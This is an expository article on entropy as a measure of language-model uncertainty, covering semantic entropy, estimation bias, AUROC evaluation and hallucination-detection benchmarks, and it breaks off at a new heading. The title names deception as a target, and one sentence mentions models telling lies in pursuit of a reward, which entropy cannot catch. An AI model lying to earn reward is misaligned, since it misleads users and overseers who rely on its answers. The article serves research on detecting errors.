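# Output entropy as a proxy for uncertainty, calibration, creativity, exploration and deception in language models

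## What the entropy of a language model's output is

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Researchers can compute entropy without knowing the right answer, which makes it attractive when the property they care about is hard to observe. They have used it to judge whether a model knows the answer, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it is being creative, exploring during training, or deceiving.

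In this literature, "entropy" refers to at least four quantities, and two of them can rank the same pair of prompts in opposite orders. A claim that "entropy predicts errors" therefore means little unless the reader knows which quantity it refers to.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often three or four characters long. A large vocabulary holds about 200,000 tokens. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the program draws a special end marker.

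Temperature is a setting of the sampling program. The program divides every score z by the temperature T before applying softmax, so that the probability of token v becomes

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T), with the sum running over all tokens w.

Suppose only three tokens could follow "The capital of Australia is", with scores of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The model's scores are the same in all three cases. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, remark that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. Many sampling programs also keep only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or the most probable tokens that together reach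 a set share of the probability (nucleus sampling). An entropy value is hard to interpret unless these settings are reported with it.

Claude Shannon's formula for the entropy of a set of outcomes x with probabilities p(x) is

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

The surprisal of an outcome, −ln p(x), is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprisal. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n outcomes are equally likely. For the three tokens above, it is 0.44 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2, against a maximum of ln 3 = 1.10. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of options, so a distribution with an entropy of 0.83 nats is as spread out as an even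 choice among 2.3 tokens.

### Four quantities with one name

**Token entropy** is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. It has one value at each position in a response, and researchers usually report the average. Computing it requires the model's full next-token probabilities but only one response.

**Sequence entropy** applies the formula to complete responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. There are too many possible responses to list, but by the chain rule of probability, the entropy of the whole equals the entropy of the first token, plus the expected entropy of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Each expected entropy is an average over all the ways the response could have begun. Herbold and Lemmerich give the example of a prompt after which the model starts with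 "foo" 49% of the time and with "bar" 49% of the time. Adding up the token entropies along a response that starts with "foo" leaves out everything that could have happened after "bar".

Sequence entropy can be estimated by sampling responses. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the sum of token entropies along a randomly sampled response is an unbiased estimate of sequence entropy, meaning that it is correct on average. An estimate from a single response can still be far off, so in practice one averages several. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025), for example, used four responses of 100 tokens per prompt.

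**Answer-level entropy** is the entropy of only the final answers in a model's responses. A program extracts the answer from each of many sampled responses, such as the number at the end of a mathematical solution, and computes the entropy from how often each answer occurs. Two solutions that reach 42 by different routes count as the same outcome.

**Semantic entropy** groups sampled responses that mean the same thing and applies the formula to the groups, even when there is no short final answer to extract. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it, using a second language model to judge whether two responses imply each other and adding up the probabilities of the responses in each group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version that counts the samples in each group instead,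 for models whose developers do not release token probabilities, and found that it performed about as well.

| Quantity | Distribution over | What one needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | the next token | token probabilities, one response |
| Sequence entropy | complete responses | token probabilities, several samples |
| Answer-level entropy | extracted final answers | many samples, a rule for extracting the answer |
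| Semantic entropy | meanings | many samples, a judge of sameness; token probabilities optional |

Users often have only partial access to token probabilities. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), some vendors, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, returned token log-probabilities through their APIs as of late 2025. These APIs return probabilities only along the generated response, and users have to group the missing tokens at each position into a single "other" category. Entropy computed this way is probably slightly too low, according to the paper.

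The name a paper gives its measure is not a reliable guide to which quantity it measured. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), a study of how the position of information in a prompt affects multilingual models, reports an "average predictive entropy" whose formula is the mean surprisal of the tokens in one response. Mean surprisal depends on the tokens the sampling program drew, whereas token entropy averages over all the tokens it could have drawn. The two agree in expectation when the program samples at random from the model's own probabilities. They can differ considerably when it always takes the most likely token, because that token's surprisal is never more than the entropy and is usually less.

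### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and gets five different wordings:

| Wording | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| Australia's capital is Canberra | 1 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 2 | Sydney |

Taking the sample frequencies as probabilities, the entropy over wordings is

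−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.557 nats.

Grouped by meaning, the ten answers split six to four, and the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673 nats.

The chain rule accounts for the gap. A wording fixes its meaning, so the entropy over wordings equals the entropy over meanings plus the average entropy of the wording once the meaning is settled. Among the six Canberra answers the wordings split 3, 2 and 1, which gives 1.011 nats. Among the four Sydney answers they split evenly, which gives 0.693. Weighting by how often each meaning occurs,

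0.6 × 1.011 + 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.884 nats,

and 0.673 + 0.884 = 1.557. More than half of the entropy over wordings is variation in phrasing. In effective numbers of options, the model spreads over 4.7 wordings but only 2.0 answers.

Two sets of answers can also have the same entropy over wordings but different entropies over meanings. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with two cases in which a model is asked for the capital of France. In the first, the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. In the second, it answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats in both cases, but the entropy over meanings is 0.94 nats in the first and 0.33 nats in the second.

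Answer-level and semantic entropy are equal in the Canberra example because a program that picks out the city's name produces the same two groups as a judge of meaning. Sequence, answer-level and semantic entropy differ only in the rule that sorts responses into categories. Merging categories can lower the entropy but never raise it, so sequence entropy is always at least as large as the other two. Sequence entropy alone doesn't show how much of the spread concerns the answer.

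### Response length

Average token entropy and sequence entropy can rank prompts in opposite orders, because answer length varies between prompts. Suppose one prompt draws ten-token answers with 0.2 nats of entropy at each token, and another draws 200-token answers with 0.05 nats at each. Average token entropy is four times higher for the first prompt, but sequence entropy is 2 nats for the first and 10 for the second.

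A single prompt doesn't have a constant either if its responses vary in length. If the first token is an even choice between two options and every later token is certain, the sequence entropy is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, however long the two continuations are. If one response is two tokens long and the other 100, their average token entropies are 0.347 and 0.007, which average 0.177. But dividing the sequence entropy by the mean length of 51 tokens gives 0.014.

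Variation in length also contributes to sequence entropy. Since a response determines its length, the chain rule splits sequence entropy into the entropy of the length plus the entropy of the response given its length. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) uses this decomposition in a study of text representations. If a model always gives the same sentences but sometimes stops after one and sometimes after three, its sequence entropy is positive only because the length varies.

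Researchers usually average entropy per token to try to remove the effect of length. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes expected uncertainty does not depend on length, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes false. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, translate sentences, solve school mathematics problems and summarise news articles, and fitted a straight line of each uncertainty score against response length. A score based on the probability of the whole response rose with length, as expected, but average token entropy fell. On the translation tasks, standard quality scores hardly changed with length, so longer translations had lower entropy without being better. In mathematics, accuracy fell as solutions grew longer, so a measure of uncertainty should rise with length there. Their correction subtracts the fitted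 line from each score, then adds back the part of the trend that reflects quality on tasks where quality varies with length.

Per-token figures are in different units when models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. On one collection of poems, *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) counted 3.75 characters per token for one model and 4.16 for three others, and it converts all figures to characters before comparing them. Comparisons of the same model before and after some training avoid this problem if the tokenizer stays the same.

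### Estimating entropy from a few samples

Answer-level and semantic entropy are estimated from samples, typically about ten per question. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, treats sample frequencies as the true probabilities. It therefore gives no probability to unsampled answers, and its result is too low on average. With ten samples, the estimate cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats, but the true entropy of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50 meanings is ln 50 = 3.91 nats.

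McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall on real models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. The true semantic entropy is unknown, so they used an estimate from 100 samples in its place and found that estimates from ten samples were lower on average. Under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, they expect ten samples to miss at least one meaning when there are more than four. Errors in grouping can instead inflate the estimate, as when a judge treats trivial differences in wording as differences in meaning.

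Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a few field samples, and their corrections also apply here. A classic estimate of the probability of the unseen categories is the number of categories observed exactly once, divided by the sample size. In the Canberra example, one wording occurs once, so the estimated chance that an eleventh answer would have a new wording is 1 in 10. No meaning occurs only once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is zero. Small samples distort entropy more when the categories are finer, so the Chao–Shen correction, which builds on this estimate, raises the entropy over wordings from 1.557 to about 1.80 nats but the entropy over meanings only from 0.673 to 0.675.

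No correction removes the bias in general. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, compared eight estimators on simulated data with ten samples each. With 20 to 50 equally likely categories, the plug-in estimate had a typical error of 1.39 nats, and their own method had 0.49. The gain was more modest when they used the estimators to spot wrong answers from language models. They attribute this partly to the task, which only requires wrong answers to score higher than right ones. Estimates that are all too low can still rank questions roughly correctly. The bias has a more direct effect on studies that report the entropy value itself or compare values from different numbers of samples.

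### Base models, preference tuning and reinforcement learning

What an entropy value means also depends on the model's training. A **base model** is trained only to predict text. Its loss on each token of the training text is that token's surprisal, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Training therefore pushes the model's spread over continuations towards the spread in human writing.

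**Preference tuning** trains such a model further, towards responses that people or automated judges prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a second model. Both methods usually penalize moving far from the starting model, but neither trains the model's probabilities to match frequencies in text.

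**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** (RLVR) suits mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RLVR researchers track what they call policy entropy, which in practice is nearly always average token entropy.

### What makes a measure a valid proxy

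In all five uses, researchers measure entropy as a proxy for something they cannot observe directly. A valid proxy must be reliably higher when its target is present. This relationship must also hold when the model or task changes, or else each new setting needs new evidence. Entropy must also predict the target better than simpler measures do. If counting the words in a response predicts errors equally well, there is little reason to generate ten samples and compute their entropy.

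The usual measure of tracking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). When the target is a wrong answer, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose the score is entropy, and three wrong answers have entropies of 1.6, 0.9 and 0.2, while four right answers have 1.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. There are twelve pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 1.6 exceeds all four right ones, the one at 0.9 exceeds three, and the one at 0.2 exceeds one. The wrong answer therefore has the higher entropy in eight of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every entropy would leave it unchanged.

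An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels of right and wrong used to compute it. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that random grading errors add noise and pull scores towards 0.5, while errors that correlate with the uncertainty measure favour some measures over others. Length is their main example. Grading by word overlap with a reference answer marks down long responses, and several uncertainty measures rise with length, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. The effect can be large. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), perplexity, a measure built from average token surprisal, had an AUROC of 0.852 for a Mistral model on a set of search-engine questions under word-overlap grading, but 0.584 when a language model graded the answers.

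Length is the rival that entropy most needs to beat, since longer responses often do contain more errors. On a dataset with widely varying response lengths, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that the rate of hallucination, meaning made-up content, rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of one model's responses to 0.85 in the longest fifth. Length alone did not explain the performance of all the uncertainty measures in that study. *The Illusion of Progress* puts semantic entropy and length side by side, averaged over three question-answering datasets and graded by a language model:

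| AUROC for wrong answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of one response | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length over ten samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy performs best in both columns, by about 0.02 over the best length measure. Santilli and colleagues found that length came last among the measures they tested once language models graded the answers. The two findings differ less than they appear to, because Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer, which is also the weaker kind of length measure for Llama here. The length statistics over ten samples require as much generation as semantic entropy does. The standard deviation of length is also a crude measure of how much the samples vary, and it does not carry over from one model to the other.

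A selection rule based on entropy can also fail to carry over from one model to another. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, sampled five solutions to each problem in several mathematics competitions and, as one baseline, kept the solution with the lowest entropy. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this raised average accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, from 0.40 to 0.48. For Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, it lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.60. On the three other competition and mathematics sets, the rule changed either model's accuracy by at most 0.04. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the estimates of both changes are imprecise, but the rule did not reliably improve accuracy, even across two models of similar size on the same problems.

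## Entropy as a sign that a model does not know the answer

A language model that lacks an answer often produces one anyway, in the same fluent style as its correct answers. The argument for using entropy to spot these inventions runs as follows:

1. A model that does not know the answer to a question usually invents one.
2. Nothing the model has learned settles what it invents, so its inventions differ from sample to sample.
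3. A model that does know gives answers that agree in meaning, even if the wording varies.
4. Disagreement in meaning between samples is therefore a sign that the model does not know.

The usual explanation for the first premise, repeated in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), is that training rewards fluent answers rather than well-judged refusals. The premise is weaker for models trained to decline. If a model replies "I don't know" ten times out of ten, its answers form a single group and their entropy is zero, even though the model has said that it doesn't know.

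Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the second premise with a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. They deliberately exclude misconceptions learned from false training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. A model can repeat any of these on every sample, in which case the entropy is zero. The third premise fails for questions with several right answers, because a well-informed model may give a different one each time.

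High entropy is a sign that the model is unreliable on a question, but it doesn't show which answer is correct. In the sotorasib case, the right and wrong answers get the same score because both come from the same set of samples.

### How semantic entropy works

The program first samples the answers. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten per question at temperature 1, cutting off some unlikely tokens. They drew one more at temperature 0.1, which gives an answer close to the model's most likely one, and graded only that answer as right or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues found that raising the temperature made the samples more varied, which uncovered more of the possible meanings, but also made them less accurate. A temperature of 0.5 worked best for their models. Farquhar and colleagues found that their results depended little on the sampling settings.

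The program then groups the answers by two-way entailment, putting two answers together if each implies the other, given the question. It needs the question because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing. It tests both directions because a precise answer implies a vague one but not the reverse. This strictness sometimes causes false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although the answers were compatible.

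To save work, the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group it matches, or starts a new one. This assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Without this shortcut, ten answers could require 45 pairwise comparisons, each in two directions. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. On 300 hand-labelled answers, it judged sameness correctly 92.7% of the time for one dataset and 95.5% for the other. Farquhar and colleagues settled on prompting GPT-3.5 instead.

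Next, each group needs a probability. In the counted version this is just the group's share of the samples. The likelihood-weighted version adds up the model's own probabilities for the answers in the group, usually after adjusting each for length by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Adjusted values can add up to more than 1, so the program divides by their total. Suppose three samples read "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Sydney", with adjusted probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The two groups have sums of 0.9 and 0.3, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after division by 1.2, and the semantic entropy is

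−(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56 nats.

At this step, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) averaged −ln p over the groups with equal weight, which gives 0.84 for probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) instead weighted each group by its probability, as in the formula above. Both papers call the result semantic entropy, but their values are not directly comparable.

Acting on the score requires a threshold above which to distrust the answer, which the algorithm does not supply. Choosing one sensibly takes a set of questions with known answers, to measure how many errors each threshold catches and how many correct answers it flags by mistake. The counted version also limits the choice. Ten samples can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so there are at most 42 possible scores. Questions whose sampled answers all fall into one group score zero, so no threshold can separate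 right answers from wrong ones among these questions.

### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on base models from Meta's OPT family, using versions with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, and CoQA contains questions about a passage that the model reads first. Among ten samples per question, the largest model's answers had these properties:

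| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Distinct meanings when the answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Distinct meanings when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The middle rows show that the model's answers varied more when it was wrong, which directly supports the argument. The number of distinct meanings alone provided most of the signal on TriviaQA but much less of it on CoQA. With the largest model, semantic entropy also beat entropy over wordings and p(True), a method in which the model sees several of its own answers and judges whether a proposed one is true. Kuhn and colleagues graded answers by word overlap with a reference, a practice that Santilli and colleagues later criticized. But Kuhn and colleagues report that other matching rules gave similar results.

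The 2024 study, published in *Nature*, moved to models tuned for chat or instructions and to answers a sentence long. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets: TriviaQA, questions from Google searches, biomedical questions, general-knowledge questions and elementary mathematics problems. They withheld the supporting passages that some datasets include, because the models made too few errors with them. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROCs were:

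| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| p(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, a problem that semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that arbitrary errors must be a large share of all errors, because the classifier could in principle detect errors of any kind yet did worse than a method that detects only arbitrary ones. That inference is shaky because the classifier was a simple one with 400 training questions per dataset, which may be why it did worse.

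Longer texts need an extra step, because two sampled biographies may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, then split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged it across the claim's questions. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than an adapted p(True), although p(True) was slightly more accurate when they discarded the most suspect fifth of the claims.

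### A clinical test

In 2025, researchers tested semantic entropy on 1,670 question–answer pairs based on the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. GPT-4o answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity. On a subset of 105 questions where specialists judged the answers, semantic entropy scored 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.00), while perplexity scored 0.57, close to guessing.

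The jump from 0.76 to 0.97 may mean that random grading errors had lowered the first figure. But 105 questions is a small sample and may have included easier cases. The researchers report that grouping by meaning succeeded for only 30% of the questions, although the scores remained informative when the grouping was incomplete. The method suits examination questions, which have agreed answers, better than it would suit many questions from patients.

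### Where the method stands in 2026

Semantic entropy has done less well in recent comparisons. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods of detecting hallucinations on the same generated answers across 17 datasets. They left out refusals and had GPT-4o-mini grade the other answers. The table gives AUROCs for five of the methods, averaged over the question-answering datasets. Self-evaluation asks the model whether its own answer is true. SelfCheckGPT measures whether other samples contradict the main answer. SAPLMA is a classifier that learns to predict errors from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally at each token.

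| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy comes last in every column, behind even perplexity, which needs only one answer. SAPLMA has an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers from the same datasets. SelfCheckGPT did better than semantic entropy without this advantage, by 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, using the same five samples per question. The samples must have contained information about errors that semantic entropy lost by grouping them.

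These results conflict with earlier ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Illusion of Progress* measured 0.773 for semantic entropy on three question-answering datasets, against 0.625 here. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and their average includes multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions. Either difference could contribute to the gap, but the experiments don't show how much.

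Results are similar for larger commercial models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions. On GPT-5.4, the standard form of semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, mainly because when the model was wrong, its sampled answers to a question often formed a single group, which gives an entropy of zero. The share of wrong answers with zero entropy ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on questions about invented financial texts. At 99%, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, because a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one.

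On some datasets, entropy probably missed GPT-5.4's errors because of how the answers were grouped, not because the model repeated its mistakes. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, rather than using two-way entailment. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning. Two sums of money that differ in one digit have very similar embeddings, so a wrong sum could be grouped with the right one. The researchers also tried Von Neumann entropy, which uses the degrees of similarity directly and needs no groups. It raised the AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750 on the financial texts and from 0.500 to 0.774 on reading handwritten cheques, so the samples did vary more when the model was wrong. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, it reached only 0.549, which suggests that the model really did repeat its mistakes there.

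Pawar and colleagues' TopK score beat standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets for GPT-5.4. The score adds the average entropy over the most likely tokens to a measure of how much the average log-probability varies between samples. But GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term was zero and the score measured only how much the model's confidence varied between samples. Over all models and datasets, classifiers trained on both token and meaning features led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons, and scores based on meaning alone led in one. Most of these rankings are uncertain because there were so few questions.

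In very small models, the signal can even reverse. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Self-evaluation did best, with an AUROC of 0.688. However, the study pooled three subject areas whose hallucination rates differed by a factor of up to 37. Pooling alone can produce a reversal if the area with the fewest errors also has the most varied answers.

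Methods that use a model's hidden states do better across languages too. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The one trained on hidden states outperformed both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, but it did poorly when trained on English examples and tested in another language. Semantic entropy's main remaining advantage is that it needs no labelled examples, which matters most when new questions are unlike any already graded.

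### Predicting semantic entropy from a model's internal state

Semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer because it requires sampling several answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this extra computation by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. For each training question, they record the hidden state while the model writes one answer. They then sample ten more answers, compute the semantic entropy and label it high or low, using the cut-off that minimizes the total squared distance between each score and its group's average. The probe is a logistic regression that learns to predict this label from the hidden state. Training requires no correct answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

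The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They worked nearly as well on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Kossen and colleagues also checked that the probes respond to what the model can answer and not just to the style of the question. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages. One very high result, on the biomedical dataset, is probably due to the many yes–no questions in that dataset. These questions allow few distinct answers, so a probe could do well just by recognizing them.

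Predicting entropy is useful only if it helps to predict errors. On datasets used in training, the entropy probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On datasets not used in training, they scored 2 to 10 AUROC points higher on average, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a model's hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on the outside world. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still predicted errors more accurately than the entropy probes.

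In the later comparison by Li and colleagues, the order was often reversed, with the probe outperforming semantic entropy. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.810 and semantic entropy had 0.625. For Qwen3 14B the figures were 0.729 and 0.587, though for Llama 3.2 3B the two were equal. A probe can outperform the quantity it is trained to predict because training on many questions averages out the noise in estimates from five samples. It may also pick up other signs of difficulty that accompany high entropy. A probe's success is therefore only indirect evidence that high entropy indicates that a model does not know the answer.

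### Scores from a single response

Token entropy is cheaper still, because the model computes the necessary probabilities while it writes. Averaging it over the response, however, hides a brief spike of uncertainty at a name or a date. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose the Calibrated Entropy Score, which combines the average with the highest value:

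CES = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy)).

Here F(h) is the share of tokens with entropy at most h in a set of reference responses. If a response's average token entropy is above that of 64% of the reference tokens and its highest token entropy is above that of 81%, its score is √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. The references can be responses a judge has labelled correct, or all available responses if errors are fairly rare.

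Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 responses per model-dataset pair. The token entropies of correct and hallucinated responses differed, but the median standardized difference in means was 0.19, which is conventionally considered small. The shapes of the two distributions also differed in all 80 pairs after the team removed the difference in means. Statistical tests that pool thousands of tokens can detect tiny differences, so this result is little evidence that the shape is useful for spotting errors.

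The detection results are more informative. These are averages over the eight datasets for two of the ten models, which the paper presents as representative:

| AUROC for hallucinations | Responses needed | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score | one | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Length-normalized entropy | one | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy, likelihood-weighted | several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
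| Semantic entropy, counted | several | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

Kernel language entropy is related to semantic entropy, but it measures degrees of similarity between samples instead of sorting them into separate groups. Across all 80 combinations, Villani and colleagues could not statistically distinguish their score from kernel language entropy, semantic entropy or the other leading methods that use several samples. The test might miss a modest difference, but the result still makes the extra computation hard to justify on these tasks.

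The new formula improves on ordinary length-normalized entropy by only about 0.005 for both models in the table. Even that gain may be slightly overstated, because Villani and colleagues compared 44 ways of summarizing the token entropies on the same experiments and the reported formula ranked best. They also used the same responses to build the reference distribution and to measure performance, though this should matter little for the version that doesn't use correctness labels. The score is weaker for responses of fewer than ten tokens, and the experiments covered only short answers in which the model always chose its most likely token.

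### Knowledge and reasoning

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it reasons incorrectly. The argument for entropy concerns the first kind of error, so entropy should work better on questions of knowledge. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues tested this in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (2025), using MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories. They measured token entropy where the model gives the number of its chosen option, and had another language model judge whether each question needed complex reasoning.

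| AUROC for wrong answers | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| All questions without complex reasoning | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| All questions with complex reasoning | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Biology and mathematics fit the expectation, and Sychev and colleagues conclude that the amount of reasoning is the key factor. The rest of the table supports this conclusion only weakly. When they divided the questions by amount of reasoning instead of by subject, the gap shrank to between 0.03 and 0.07. Law depends heavily on knowledge, yet it scores below mathematics for both Phi-4 and Qwen 72B. The model matters more than either division, since Qwen 72B scores as high on mathematics as Phi-4 does on biology.

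The models in this experiment also had to choose an option immediately. Entropy at that token measures how settled the choice is before any reasoning, and a model that writes out its reasoning first may behave differently. Li and colleagues had models write out solutions to mathematics problems. For all four models, length-normalized entropy over several samples detected errors better in mathematics than in question answering. For Qwen3 14B, the AUROC was 0.825 in mathematics and 0.625 in question answering. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 on the same mathematics problems, perhaps because it is hard to judge whether two long solutions imply each other. Answer-level entropy avoids that difficulty by comparing only the final answers.

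## Questions with one right answer and questions with several

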